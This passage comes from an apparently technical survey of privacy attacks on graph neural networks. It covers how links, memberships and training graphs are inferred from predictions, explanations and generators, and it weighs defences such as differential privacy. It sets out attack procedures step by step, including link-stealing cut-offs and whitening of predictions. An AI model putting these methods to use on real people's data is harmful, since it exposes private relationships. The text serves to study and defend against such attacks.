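A graph with a false link can fit the labels better than the real graph. In the four-person graph, suppose the correct label is "no" for everyone, so lower values fit better. Ana's value is 1 with no links, and the real friendships lower it to 0.417. Adding a false friendship between Cal and Dee improves the fit further, because it lowers Cal's value from 0.167 to 0.111 and changes nobody else's. Cal and Dee have the same feature, so the middle part of the loss doesn't penalise the false link, and only the preference for fewer links does.

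An attacker with both the parameters and the exact prediction vectors would be much better able to recover the hidden links. Of the 64 possible graphs of four people, only the real one gives the values 0.417, 0.278, 0.167 and 0. GraphMI doesn't use these values, and an attacker can't calculate them from the parameters alone because the calculation also requires the hidden links.

*Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (Olatunji, Funke and colleagues, 2022) later reported AUCs of 0.79 to 0.86 for GraphMI on four citation graphs. On a 3,000-person version of Credit, GraphMI scored 0.51, while comparing people's features alone scored 0.72. Credit links people with similar spending and payment patterns, so their features are an unusually good guide to who is linked.

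Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that links with more influence on the model's predictions were easier to recover. They also designed versions for attackers who can't see the parameters but can submit candidate graphs and see the predicted labels. They left it to future work to study graphs in which linked nodes tend to differ. Zhou and colleagues later compared GraphMI with their own search on such graphs.

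### Explanations

An explanation that names the neighbours behind a prediction directly reveals links. Olatunji, Funke and colleagues therefore studied explanations that score only a person's own features. These seem safe to share with someone who already has the features, such as the division that supplies them in Wu and colleagues' example of the internet firm.

But even these scores depend on links. Suppose the explanation for each person in the four-person graph is the change in their value after two layers when their own feature changes by 1. The score is 0.417 for Ana and Cal, 0.444 for Ben and 1 for Dee. Dee's score is 1 because her value depends on nobody else, so anyone who sees her explanation can tell that she has no friends.

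The researchers tested three ways of producing explanations:

- Gradient methods measure how sensitive the prediction is to each feature, as in the example above.
- Perturbation methods look for the features that matter by changing the model's input and watching the prediction. Zorro and GNNExplainer work this way.
- Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the node and its neighbourhood, then explain that model instead. GraphLIME is one.

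The simplest attack guesses that two nodes are linked if their explanations are similar. The table gives its AUC for several kinds of explanation, as well as the AUC of attacks that don't use explanations. Half the test pairs were linked. CoraML is the version of Cora with 2,995 papers, and Bitcoin is a graph of 3,783 trading accounts whose holders rate how much they trust each other.

| What the attacker uses | Cora | CoraML | Bitcoin |
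|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.535 |
| Features and predictions | 0.795 | 0.725 | 0.532 |
| Features, labels and parameters (GraphMI) | 0.856 | 0.808 | 0.585 |
| Gradient explanations | 0.984 | 0.890 | 0.681 |
| Zorro explanations | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.427 |
| GNNExplainer explanations | 0.537 | 0.484 | 0.551 |
| GraphLIME explanations | 0.505 | 0.520 | 0.504 |

Gradient explanations leaked the most on all three graphs. One likely reason is that a gradient explanation has a score for every feature, or 1,433 numbers per paper on Cora, compared with seven probabilities in a prediction vector. Every attack that worked on the two citation graphs did worse on Bitcoin, where each account has only eight features. An attack that combined gradient explanations with features and labels still had an AUC of 0.916 on Cora when the attacker had explanations for only 30% of the papers.

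The table probably understates what predictions alone reveal. He and colleagues reached 0.929 on Cora by comparing predictions directly, while the attack in the second row also subtracts a reference model's results. If 0.929 is the fairer baseline, gradient explanations add about 0.05 on Cora instead of 0.19, and GraphMI does worse than an attacker who sees only predictions. The two studies used different test pairs, so the comparison is rough.

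The explanations that leaked most were also among the least useful. Olatunji, Funke and colleagues kept the features that each explanation marked as important, replaced the rest with random values, and checked whether the model's prediction stayed the same. On Cora, the prediction stayed the same 23% of the time with gradient explanations and 89% of the time with Zorro. An operator who switched from gradients to Zorro would get better explanations and leak less, though Zorro still revealed more on Cora than the features did. GNNExplainer's explanations leaked little because they marked nearly all features as equally important, and GraphLIME's leaked little because they contained too few features.

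### Synthetic graphs

A generator reveals part of its training data if it reproduces graphs it has memorised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, tested this on diffusion models that turn random noise into realistic graphs. They used six collections of small graphs, including molecules, proteins and networks of film actors from the database IMDB. Their attack assumes that a model produces several near-copies of any graph it has memorised:

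1. Generate 1,000 graphs.
2. For each one, find the most similar other graph in the set, matching up their nodes by features and links.
3. Keep the 10% of pairs that match best.
4. Rebuild a training graph from each pair by keeping only the links that both graphs contain.

Across the six collections and three models, the F1 score for links ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. The attack recovered 3% to 22% of the training graphs exactly. The paper's introduction gives 36% as the highest share of exact matches, but in its results table that figure is for graphs with an F1 above 0.75.

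These scores measure similarity in shape, since the rebuilt nodes have no names. The researchers matched the nodes of each rebuilt graph with those of every training graph and kept the best score. Even without steps 2 to 4, generated graphs did fairly well, scoring 0.77 for the model and collection where the attack scored 0.99. The exact matches are stronger evidence, because unprocessed generated graphs exactly matched at most 5% of the training graphs. Checking how often the rebuilt graphs match real graphs outside the training data would show how many of these matches are coincidences.

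An exact match could expose a company's secret molecule. If the training graphs were people's circles of friends, a match would show how the people in a circle were connected, but an attacker would need other information to identify them.

Properties of the whole collection are much easier to infer, because a good generator is designed to reproduce them. On one IMDB collection, the average number of links per node in the generated graphs was within 0.005 of the true average, 5.27. An owner who considers such averages secret can't safely release synthetic graphs that preserve them.

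Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell that a graph was in the training data. The attacker feeds the graph to the generator, collects 100 outputs, and measures how similar they are. Outputs for a training graph tend to be more alike. The AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.999 when the attacker had practised on graphs from the same collection. The attacker needs access to the generator and must already have the whole graph, so someone who receives only a file of synthetic graphs can't use this attack.

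## How large is the risk in practice, and for whom?

In a test on the citation graph CiteSeer, an attack that compares predictions found 99% of the links, and 79% of the links it reported were real. But half the pairs in the test were linked, while fewer than one pair in 1,000 is linked in the real graph. If an attacker ran the attack over the whole graph, about 99.7% of the links it reported would be false. Attackers who report only the pairs that seem most likely to be linked do much better, and some links are far easier to find than others.

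The attack is the clustering method that He and colleagues suggested for choosing a cut-off. Because half the test pairs were linked, its precision and recall determine the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.991 × 0.212 / 0.788 ≈ 0.267

The attack therefore wrongly marked about 27% of the unlinked pairs. Over the whole graph, the same rates give:

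1. CiteSeer's 3,327 papers form 5,532,801 pairs, of which 4,552, or 0.08%, are linked.
2. The attack finds 99.1% of the linked pairs, or about 4,500.
3. It wrongly marks 26.7% of the unlinked pairs, or about 1.47 million.
4. Precision is 4,500 / (4,500 + 1,470,000), or about 0.3%.

About one claim in 330 would be right, compared with about one in 1,200 for pairs picked at random. The attack helps, but not enough for anyone to act on a single claim. He and colleagues drew their unlinked pairs at random, so 27% should be a fair estimate for the whole graph. However, clustering all 5.5 million pairs might move the cut-off, and an attacker could choose a stricter one.

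### Strangers and friends of friends

Random unlinked pairs are also the easiest to reject. Song and colleagues point out that most are too far apart for the model to pass any information between them. An attack tested on such pairs can therefore score well without being able to tell a friend from a friend of a friend.

Suppose each paper in Cora had 100 others exactly two links away. Only about 3.7% of random unlinked pairs would be that close. An attack that marked every pair within two links as linked would find all the links, and its precision would be 96% in a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. But for a paper with four links, about the average, it would report 100 false links along with the four real ones.

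Friends of friends are hard to distinguish from friends because sharing friends affects predictions in much the same way as being friends. Suppose Ivy and Jon have the same four friends, and their own features are 1 and 0. If they aren't friends, one round of averaging each person's features with their friends' shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 0.2. If they are friends, both average over the same six people, and the difference is 0. If they weren't friends and had only one friend each, whom they shared, the difference would be 0.5, so people who aren't friends are easier to mistake for friends when they share more friends.

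This is why Song and colleagues used people exactly two links away as the unlinked pairs in their tests, where attacks that compare predictions had an F1 score of about 0.2. The attacker labeled as many pairs "linked" as there were real links, so precision equaled recall, and about one in five of those labels was right. The 0.2 is a rough summary, because one version of the attack, which compares predictions for accounts linked to the target and the candidate, reached an F1 of 0.55 against a GCN on LastFM.

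Predictions can reveal something even when the F1 score in this test is low. People usually have many more friends of friends than friends, so random guesses would be right much less than a fifth of the time. The attack by He and colleagues had an AUC of 0.91 on LastFM against three of the four kinds of GNN, and between 0.57 and 0.76 on the Twitch graphs against most models.

The right comparison pairs depend on what the attacker wants to know. If an employer wants to know whether two people in the same office are friends, those two people probably share many contacts, so Song and colleagues' test is the better guide. Someone searching a whole network for any friendship will mostly encounter pairs of distant strangers, but there are so many of these pairs that the density calculation matters more. A test with equal numbers of friends and random strangers represents neither case well.

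Attacks that change an input are less affected by low density. LinkTeller had a precision of 71.8% on the Russian Twitch graph, even though only about 0.4% of the pairs were linked. The change doesn't affect the model's output for distant strangers, so adding more of them to the graph creates no extra false positives. The attacker's mistakes come from people a few links away, so the number of mistakes depends on how many people are in each neighbourhood.

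### Finding a few links with few mistakes

An attacker who only compares predictions can also reduce mistakes by reporting just the most similar pairs. Agbaje and Olufowobi (2026), in *Revisiting Asymmetries in Black-box Link Stealing against Graph Neural Networks*, argue that researchers should judge attacks this way, because privacy depends on the worst case and an average can hide a small set of links that are easy to find. They measured how many links an attack finds at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

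An attack that compared a two-layer GCN's predictions by correlation distance found 20.3% of the links in Cora at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Over the whole graph, it would find about 1,100 of the 5,429 links and wrongly flag about 3,660 of the 3.66 million unlinked pairs. Its precision would be about 23%, roughly 75 times that of the clustering attack on CiteSeer, but most of the pairs it flagged would still be unlinked.

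What the attacker already knows matters just as much. The table gives each attack's precision for different lists of candidate pairs, assuming its true and false positive rates stay the same.

| Share of candidate pairs that are linked | Clustering on CiteSeer | Strict cut-off on Cora |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 78.8% | 99.5% |
| One in 10 | 29.2% | 95.8% |
| One in 100 | 3.6% | 67.2% |
| Whole graph (one in 1,215 for CiteSeer, one in 675 for Cora) | 0.3% | 23.1% |

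An attacker with a short list of likely friends could be nearly certain about the pairs that pass the strict cut-off. However, the middle rows overstate how often the attack would be right, because people on such a list tend to resemble the target or share friends with them, which raises the false positive rate. Across VK's whole friendship graph, only about 1.5 pairs in a million are linked, so the strict attack would be right about once in 3,300 claims, even if it worked as well as it does on Cora.

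The 23% is also much less certain than it looks. Agbaje and Olufowobi list 1,056 pairs for Cora when they report how long the attacks take. If half of these were unlinked, as is usual, the test had about 528 unlinked pairs. One false positive would be a rate of 0.19%, so "0.1%" can only mean that the attack made none. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.57%, which would make precision over the whole graph about 5%.

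On the other two citation graphs, AUC was a poor guide to how many links the attack found at the strict false positive rate. On CiteSeer, the AUC was 0.959 and the attack found 20.7% of the links at that rate. On PubMed, the AUC was still 0.873, but the attack found no more than about 0.1% of the links with any of the eight distance measures. PubMed's false positive rate is more reliable because its test was larger. Agbaje and Olufowobi found that the model's predictions were more confident on PubMed and that the highest-scoring unlinked pairs had nearly identical scores, which makes it hard to set a cut-off that excludes them.

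### Links within a group and between groups

Exposure also depends on whether the model puts two people in the same category. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) first showed this in *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*. They grouped pairs by predicted labels and measured the attack's AUC for each group. The table gives their results for cosine distance against a GCN.

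| Graph | Same predicted label | Different predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.697 | 0.926 |
| CiteSeer | 0.738 | 0.934 |
| PubMed | 0.777 | 0.932 |
| PROTEINS (chemical) | 0.501 | 0.965 |
| German (bank clients) | 0.628 | 0.819 |
| COX2 (chemical) | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 0.905 | 0.821 |
| Credit (card users) | 0.776 | 0.532 |

On the first five graphs, the attack was much better at finding links between people with different predicted labels than between people with the same label. If the model gives two papers a 95% probability of being about neural networks, their prediction vectors are nearly the same whether or not one cites the other. The attack can then distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones only by the small probabilities for the remaining topics. Two papers on different topics usually have very different predictions, so an unexpectedly similar pair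 stands out.

Zhang and colleagues support this with a calculation for a model that averages over neighbours. They work out how much adding a link changes the average difference between two people's values, as a share of the difference between the two labels' averages:

change for different labels = (1 + s₁)/((d₁ + 1)(d₁ + 2)) + (1 + s₂)/((d₂ + 1)(d₂ + 2))

change for the same label = | o₁/((d₁ + 1)(d₁ + 2)) − o₂/((d₂ + 1)(d₂ + 2)) |

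Here d is the number of friends each person already has, s is how many of those friends share the person's label, and o is how many have the other label. Suppose each person has four friends, three with their own label and one with the other. A new link between people with different labels changes the difference by 4/30 + 4/30, or about 27% of the gap between the groups, while one between people with the same label changes it by 1/30 − 1/30, or 0.

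The calculation leaves out individual differences within a group. A link between Ivy and Jon would bring their values together even if they had the same label, so a result of 0 doesn't mean the link leaves no trace. The result also depends on homophily, and it doesn't explain why the pattern reverses on Credit, COX2 and ogbn-arxiv. On Cora, links within three of the seven topics were easier to find than links within the other four.

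### How much of the score comes from the labels?

The split also shows a problem with the overall scores. With cosine distance on Cora, Agbaje and Olufowobi report AUCs of 0.699 for pairs with the same predicted label and 0.895 for pairs with different ones, but 0.914 for all pairs together. The overall score is higher than either part because linked papers usually have the same label, so the attack can score better by detecting which pairs share a label.

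The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 528 linked pairs, of which 467 had the same predicted label and 61 had different ones. If about one in six random unlinked pairs also had the same label, an attacker could reach an AUC of about 0.86 just by checking whether the labels matched. Using the probabilities would then add only about 0.05 to reach the overall score of 0.914. The 0.699 score is a clearer measure of what the probabilities reveal beyond the labels, and it is well above guessing but much less alarming than 0.914.

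At the strict false positive rate, the gap between the two groups is much less clear. Cosine distance found 24.6% of Cora's links between different labels and 20.3% of those within the same label. Correlation distance reversed the order, finding 16.4% and 22.9%. The figures for different labels depend on only 61 links, and those for the same label probably depend on fewer than 100 unlinked pairs, far too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

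Among same-label pairs on Cora, the attack found 36.3% of the links when the model's confidence was high for both papers, and 7.4% when it was lower for at least one. This suggests that people who fit a category well may be more exposed to a cautious attacker. But splitting the pairs this finely leaves even smaller groups, and a perfect score for one group on CiteSeer seems to come from a single linked pair, so these results are tentative.

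Links between groups are also much rarer, which makes them harder to find in a search of the whole graph. If Cora's links split as they did in the test, about 4,800 of them join papers with the same predicted label, out of perhaps 610,000 such pairs. Only about 630 join papers with different predicted labels, out of some 3 million pairs. Suppose an attack finds 20% of each kind of link with a false positive rate of 0.1%. About 61% of the same-label links it reports would be real, but only 4% of the different-label ones. An attacker who already suspects a friendship across a political divide might therefore confirm it easily, but might struggle to discover it by searching everyone.

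Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker a stricter cut-off for pairs with different labels. On PROTEINS, this raised accuracy on those pairs from 63% to 98%, but accuracy over all pairs rose only from 51.1% to 51.4%. Much of the improvement probably came from the attacker correctly answering "not linked" more often. On Cora and CiteSeer, the stricter cut-off made the attack slightly less accurate on average.

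### What the theorem proves

Agbaje and Olufowobi offer a theorem to explain why links between nodes with the same label are hard to find. It concerns a linked pair and an unlinked pair of nodes, where both nodes in each pair have the same predicted label. Under the theorem, the distances within the two pairs can be arbitrarily close to each other. The proof uses a model that is almost certain about all four nodes, so both distances are close to 0.

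This is correct, but it shows only that such pairs can exist. The paper concludes that even the best cut-off could do little better than guessing on same-label pairs. That would be true only if linked and unlinked pairs generally had nearly the same distances, which two specially chosen pairs can't establish. The proof also doesn't show that a trained GNN would often produce such predictions.

The argument also does not separate the two groups. If a linked pair and an unlinked pair, each made up of two nodes with different labels, have the same two prediction vectors, their distances are equal. Indistinguishable pairs can therefore exist between labels too.

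A second theorem sets a minimum distance for pairs with different predicted labels. If the model gives each node's top label a probability at least 0.7 higher than any other, the differences between the two nodes' vectors must add up to at least 1.4. But this applies to linked and unlinked pairs alike, so it doesn't show that a link is easier to detect. The case for uneven exposure comes from the measured scores and from the distances Agbaje and Olufowobi plotted. On Cora, the distances for linked and unlinked pairs overlapped heavily within labels.

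### Stretching the small differences

An attacker can recover some of the hidden information within a label by whitening the predictions. Whitening rescales data so that every direction of variation counts equally. Agbaje and Olufowobi apply it separately to each predicted label:

1. Take the square root of every probability. This makes small values count for more, since 0.81 becomes 0.9 but 0.01 becomes 0.1.
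2. Subtract the average vector for nodes with that predicted label.
3. Find the directions in which the vectors vary, and divide the values along each direction by their typical spread.
4. Compare pairs with the same predicted label by the distance between their new vectors. Leave other pairs unchanged.

Suppose predictions for one label have a typical spread of 0.2 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A linked pair differs by 0.1 in the first direction and 0.002 in the second, and an unlinked pair by 0.1 and 0.02. Before whitening, the distances are nearly equal, at 0.100 for the linked pair and 0.102 for the unlinked pair. Whitening divides each difference by the spread in that direction, so the distances become 0.54 and 2.06.

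An attention network trained on Cora showed a similar pattern. Two directions accounted for almost all the variation between same-label predictions, but it took four to six to capture most of the difference between linked and unlinked pairs. The directions also differed between topics, and rescaling one topic's predictions with another topic's pattern often made the attack perform worse. An attacker can rescale predictions without knowing any links, but needs enough predictions to estimate the spreads.

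The table shows how whitening changed the results of using correlation distance against a GCN for same-label pairs. CS, the only graph of people here, links researchers who have written a paper together.

| Graph | AUC before | AUC after | Links found at 0.1% before | Links found at 0.1% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.747 | 0.862 | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| CiteSeer | 0.835 | 0.895 | 22.1% | 16.9% |
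| PubMed | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AIDS (chemical) | 0.691 | 0.779 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Amazon photo products | 0.850 | 0.795 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| CS (co-authors) | 0.712 | 0.832 | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Whitening raised the AUC on four of the six graphs, but it clearly increased the number of links found at the strict rate only on AIDS and CS. Other distance measures sometimes improved more. With Euclidean distance on CiteSeer, the share of links found rose from 17.6% to 33.5%. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which measure to choose, but the CS results show that a simple attack can score low even when there is considerable exposure among people in the same category.

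### People with few connections

The formulas from Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a link is easier to detect when the people it connects have fewer links. In the example with four friends each, a new link between groups changed the difference by 27% of the gap. If both people had 40 friends in the same proportions, the change would be only 3.6% of the gap.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern on LastFM, where predictions for well-connected users changed less when other people's features changed. Changing the features of someone two links away from a poorly connected user could affect that user's prediction about as much as changing a direct friend's features could affect a well-connected user's prediction.

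An attacker who uses one cut-off for everyone therefore makes different mistakes about different people. The attacker mistakes friends of friends for friends when the target has few friends, and misses real friendships when the target has many. People with few connections could then be harmed by false claims as well as true ones, for example if an investigator wrongly ties them to a suspect. Setting the cut-off separately for each target, as Song and colleagues did in some tests, reduces both kinds of error.

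People with few links were also easier to identify in He, Wen and colleagues' membership attacks on Cora. This pattern doesn't hold for every kind of leak, because well-connected people have more links to expose. If an attack finds a tenth of each person's links, it exposes 30 for someone with 300 friends and one for someone with 10.

### Fairness rules

It is less clear how fairness rules change who is exposed. Zhang and colleagues note that research on fair GNNs has focused on making models perform equally well for different people. A model could be equally accurate for two groups and still reveal more of one group's links. Zhang and colleagues leave methods for reducing this unequal exposure to future work.

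Individual fairness, a common rule, requires a model to give similar people similar predictions. Its effect on link privacy should depend on how the developers define similarity. If they compare profiles, the rule would bring the predictions of similar strangers closer together, and an attacker would probably mistake more of them for friends. If they compare friend lists, the rule would build information about the graph into the predictions and could make real links easier to find. A test would need to compare models trained with and without the rule at the same accuracy, and measure each group's exposure separately.

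### Which models leak more?

How much a GNN's design affects the risk depends heavily on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues compared predictions by cosine distance on Cora, the AUC for links between nodes with different labels was 0.926 against a GCN and 0.928 against a graph attention network, but only 0.696 against GraphSAGE. They suggest that GraphSAGE memorises less of the graph because it samples neighbours at random. GraphSAGE largely lost this advantage when the attacker had node features and some known links. In that setting, He and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.883 against it on Cora, compared with 0.964 against a GCN.

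The privacy ranking of designs also changes from graph to graph, and no design was consistently safer across these experiments. With whitening and correlation distance on Cora, Agbaje and Olufowobi found 47.9% of same-label links at the strict false positive rate against an attention network, twice as many as against a GCN. On Ogbn-Products, a large graph of products, they found 16.0% against a GCN and 0.3% against an attention network. The Ogbn-Products test used 12.4 million pairs, so its false positive rate is far more reliable than Cora's.

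The features matter too. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, tested what happens when developers use language models to turn text into features. It covers ten graphs and six attacks, two each for links, labels and membership. Its 42 main configurations combine seven GNN designs with six ways of producing the features:

- Two methods ask a language model to write explanations or key phrases about each text, then convert the result into numbers with a smaller model.
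- Two take the numbers directly from a large language model.
- Two use smaller language models, which the developers fine-tune for the task.

The audit compared language-model features with "shallow" features made from word counts and Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The language-model features generally made the link attacks more successful and consistently improved the label and membership attacks. The link attacks had similar AUCs with all six methods, so the audit attributes the increase to richer text features in general and not to any particular language model.

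The proposed cause is that richer features separate nodes more clearly. On Tape-Arxiv23, a GCN with features from Linq-Embed-Mistral put linked papers closer together and unlinked ones further apart. It also widened the gap between papers with the same label and papers with different labels, and its confidence differed more between training papers and other papers. These three patterns match the three kinds of attack, but the detailed comparison covers only one graph, one GNN design and one set of language-model features, so it doesn't establish that the separation caused the leaks in the other configurations.

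Much of the increase in the label attacks' success may come from the model becoming more accurate, which would be hard to prevent without making the model less useful. One of the two attacks takes a majority vote among neighbours' labels. If these are the true labels, changing the text features can't change the result. The attack can improve only if it uses the model's predictions, and then it improves automatically as the model becomes more accurate. The other attack, infiltration, also relies on the model's predictions, so greater accuracy probably helps it too.

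The membership results are stronger evidence that richer features make the model itself leak more, because when developers choose the training nodes at random, a person's text gives no clue about whether that person is in the training set. The audit reports average accuracy and AUC for these attacks, so we can't tell whether richer features expose everyone slightly more or a few people much more.

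For social networks, accuracy improved little in return for this extra risk. The best language-model features raised a GCN's accuracy from 63.7% to 67.7% on Instagram and from 60.0% to 62.8% on Reddit, compared with a rise from 65.6% to 83.1% on Ogbn-Products.

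## What protects links and people, and what does it cost?

An operator can protect links by adding enough random noise that a model gives much the same answers with or without any one link. Differential privacy sets an exact limit on how much the answers can differ. In tests on social graphs, though, noise strong enough to stop an attack usually removed most of the benefit of using links. Defences that reduce accuracy less, such as disguising the answers or limiting queries, provide no such limit, and an attacker who knows about them can often work around them.

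### What differential privacy limits

A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring graphs G and G′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(G′) ∈ S]

The privacy budget ε sets how far apart the two probabilities can be. The factor e^ε is 2.7 when ε is 1, 148 when it is 5 and 2,981 when it is 8. What the limit means for a person depends on which graphs count as neighbours:

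- In edge-level privacy, one graph has a single link that the other lacks.
- In node-level privacy, one graph has a person, with all their links, whom the other lacks.
- In local privacy, each person randomises their own data before sending it. The limit compares any two versions of that person's data, so they don't have to trust the operator.

Suppose Eva has 200 friends. With edge-level privacy and an ε of 1, her friendship with Finn can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.7. For her whole list of friends, the limit is e^200, which is too large to offer any practical protection. An attacker could therefore learn roughly how many friends she has, or that most of them support one party, without learning much about any single friendship.

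Node-level privacy protects Eva's profile and her whole list of friends. It requires much more noise than edge-level privacy, because the noise has to hide the removal of even the best-connected person. A local method that randomises each entry in Eva's list separately, like edge-level privacy, doesn't give the whole list the same protection as a single entry. The local method also gives a weaker guarantee for each friendship. Eva's friendship with Finn appears in both their lists, so the limit on privacy loss from the two reports together is 2ε.

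### Flipping links at random

The simplest edge-level method is EdgeRand, which Wu and colleagues adapted from earlier work on clustering. It goes through every pair of people:

1. With probability 1 − s, record truthfully whether the two are linked.
2. Otherwise toss a fair coin, and record a link on heads and no link on tails.

The chance of a wrong record is s/2. The method satisfies edge-level privacy with ε = ln(2/s − 1), so this chance equals 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% when ε is 1 and 0.67% when ε is 5. The operator then trains the model on the noisy graph and uses the same graph to answer queries. Since neither step uses the real links, an attacker can't weaken the guarantee by sending more queries.

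Even a small error rate adds many false links to a sparse graph. With an ε of 4, EdgeRand would add about 71 million false links to the roughly 900,000 real ones in the Flickr graph. Wu and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried it on that graph with an ε of 4 or less.

They designed LapGraph to avoid this:

1. Use 1% of the privacy budget to get a slightly noisy count of the links, T.
2. Give each linked pair the value 1 and each unlinked pair the value 0. Add noise to every value from the Laplace distribution, with a typical size of about 1/ε.
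3. Keep the T pairs with the highest values as links.

The standard release of LastFM, a friendship graph, has 27,806 links among 7,624 listeners, or one for every 1,045 pairs. The table gives the numbers of links to expect under each of the two methods, calculated from the rules above.

| ε | EdgeRand: real links kept | EdgeRand: false links added | LapGraph: real links kept | LapGraph: false links added |
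|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | 7.8 million | 70 | 27,700 |
| 5 | 27,600 | 194,000 | 3,300 | 24,500 |
| 7 | 27,800 | 26,400 | 13,800 | 14,000 |
| 8 | 27,800 | 9,700 | 19,200 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 27,800 | 1,300 | 24,600 | 3,200 |

LapGraph keeps the graph at its original size, but when ε is 5, about 88% of its links are false. The table also shows that when ε is 8, EdgeRand keeps nearly every real link, while LapGraph loses almost a third of them. This may explain why Wu and colleagues found that EdgeRand generally gave better models when ε was large, while LapGraph protected better against their attack.

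### How often could an attacker be right?

Edge-level privacy limits the precision of any link inference attack. Let k be the density, so that a random pair has odds of k/(1 − k) of being linked before the attacker sees anything. If the links are independent of each other, seeing the model's output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. Turning the odds back into a probability gives

precision ≤ e^ε · k / (1 − k + e^ε · k)

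The denominator is never less than 1, so dropping it gives the simpler and looser bound that Wu and colleagues proved:

precision ≤ e^ε · k

For example, in a graph with a density of 1%, the simple bound stays at or below 2% only if ε is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

On LastFM, when ε is 5, the simple bound limits precision to 14% and the sharper one to 12%. The simple bound passes 100% at an ε of about 7, so it rules out nothing at higher values of ε. The sharper one still limits precision when ε is 8, but only to 74%.

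That 74% is also the share of real links in EdgeRand's noisy graph (27,800 of 37,500), so an attacker who obtained the graph and believed every link in it would reach the sharper bound exactly. The model has no way to separate the real links from the false ones either. With this method, if the noisy graph is accurate enough to help the model much, an attacker could believe most of its links.

Real and false links are equally common when ε is about ln(1/k), which is 7 for LastFM and 13.4 for VK's friendship graph. With an ε of 8, VK's graph would contain about 225 false friendships for every real one. When Song and colleagues tested their attacks against the defences from Wu and colleagues' study, models became useful only when ε reached about 8, and at that level the attack worked again.

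The bound limits an attack's precision but doesn't predict how well a particular attack will do. Someone who queries a model sees predictions that mix many links together, which are much less informative than the noisy graph itself. On the Russian Twitch graph, where about 0.4% of the tested pairs were linked, the sharper bound is 81% when ε is 7. LinkTeller's precision was 72% with no defence, so the bound doesn't rule out an equally precise attack on the defended model. Yet Wu and colleagues report that LinkTeller had relatively little success at this setting, especially on people with few links.

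The ceiling can also be too low, because real links aren't independent. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes that the owner picks a graph uniformly at random from all possible graphs, which would leave about half of all pairs linked and make every link independent of the rest. Real friendships cluster, so if Ivy and Jon share 50 friends, the 100 links to those friends suggest that Ivy and Jon are friends too. Edge-level privacy limits what a model reveals about each of those links, but together they could raise an attacker's confidence about Ivy and Jon above the ceiling.

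With an ε of 5, the ceiling is 94% for a shortlist where one in ten pairs is linked, compared with 12% for all pairs on LastFM.

People with many friends get less protection from these methods. With an ε of 5, EdgeRand adds about 50 false friends to each LastFM user's record, so only about 9% of the recorded friendships are real for someone with five real friends, compared with about 80% for someone with 200. Wu and colleagues likewise found that their attacks on protected models were substantially more successful on people with more links. Without noise, the number of links had made little difference.

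### Do protected models still benefit from links?

If a private GNN predicts no better than an ordinary neural network that ignores links, the operator should use the ordinary network, which can't leak links because it doesn't use them. Wu and colleagues compared the two at ten privacy budgets, from 1 to 10. Without noise, the GCN beat the ordinary network on every graph except the protein one, where using the links made predictions worse.

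LinkTeller's F1 score fell to almost 0 with the smallest budgets, but with large ones it was close to its score against an undefended model. In most cases the GCN was only slightly better than the ordinary network to begin with, and almost every private model that stopped the attack lost a lot of accuracy. The Russian Twitch graph with an ε of 7 was one of the few exceptions, where the private model still beat the ordinary network and the attack did fairly poorly.

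People with few links were better protected, and as ε shrank, the model's accuracy for them fell no faster than for well-connected people. On one Twitch graph, noise improved the model slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model transferred badly to this graph because the graph was much sparser than the Spanish one used for training, and that a little noise helped the model generalise.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the operator added the noise. The measured attack scores don't show how well such an attacker would do, because the researchers used the same version of LinkTeller on defended and undefended models. An attack designed for noisy graphs might do better.

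Zari and colleagues propose a narrower privacy guarantee against their own attack, in which an outsider links a new account to a target and watches whose predictions change. They count two graphs as neighbours if one has an extra node with a single link. A private model must make similar predictions before and after the new account is added, so the attacker sees little change. Node-level privacy would also protect against this attack, but with more noise than needed.

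Their defences, which use mechanisms such as LapGraph, reduced the attack's effectiveness by 71.9% on average and the model's usefulness by about 3.2%. A cut of that size would lower an attack's F1 from 0.99 to about 0.28. This is a better trade-off than Wu and colleagues found in most of their tests, but the average could hide weak protection at larger privacy budgets. The guarantee also weakens as the attacker adds accounts. With ten new accounts, the limit on privacy loss is 10ε.

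### Adding noise to the calculation

An operator can keep the real links and add noise to what the model computes from them. *GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) does this in the step where each node gathers its neighbours' values:

1. Turn each person's features into a short list of numbers, and scale every list to a length of 1.
2. Add up the lists of each person's friends.
3. Add random noise to each total.
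4. Train an ordinary classifier on the noisy totals.

Because every list has a length of 1, a single friendship can change a person's total by at most 1, so a fixed amount of noise can hide it. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 5. If Eva's 200 friends are very similar, their total is close to 200, and the noise hardly matters. A person with four friends has a total of at most 4, which is smaller than the noise. This approach should suit dense social networks much better than citation graphs. For node-level privacy, the operator also has to cap how many totals each person can contribute to.

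*LPGNet* (Kolluri, Baluja and colleagues, 2022) shares even less of the graph with the model. One network predicts each person's label from their features alone. LPGNet then counts how many of each person's friends have each predicted label, adds noise to the counts, and gives them to a second network along with the features. One friendship changes only one count for each of the two friends, so a little noise can hide it. If the counts become too noisy to help, the second network can still use the features.

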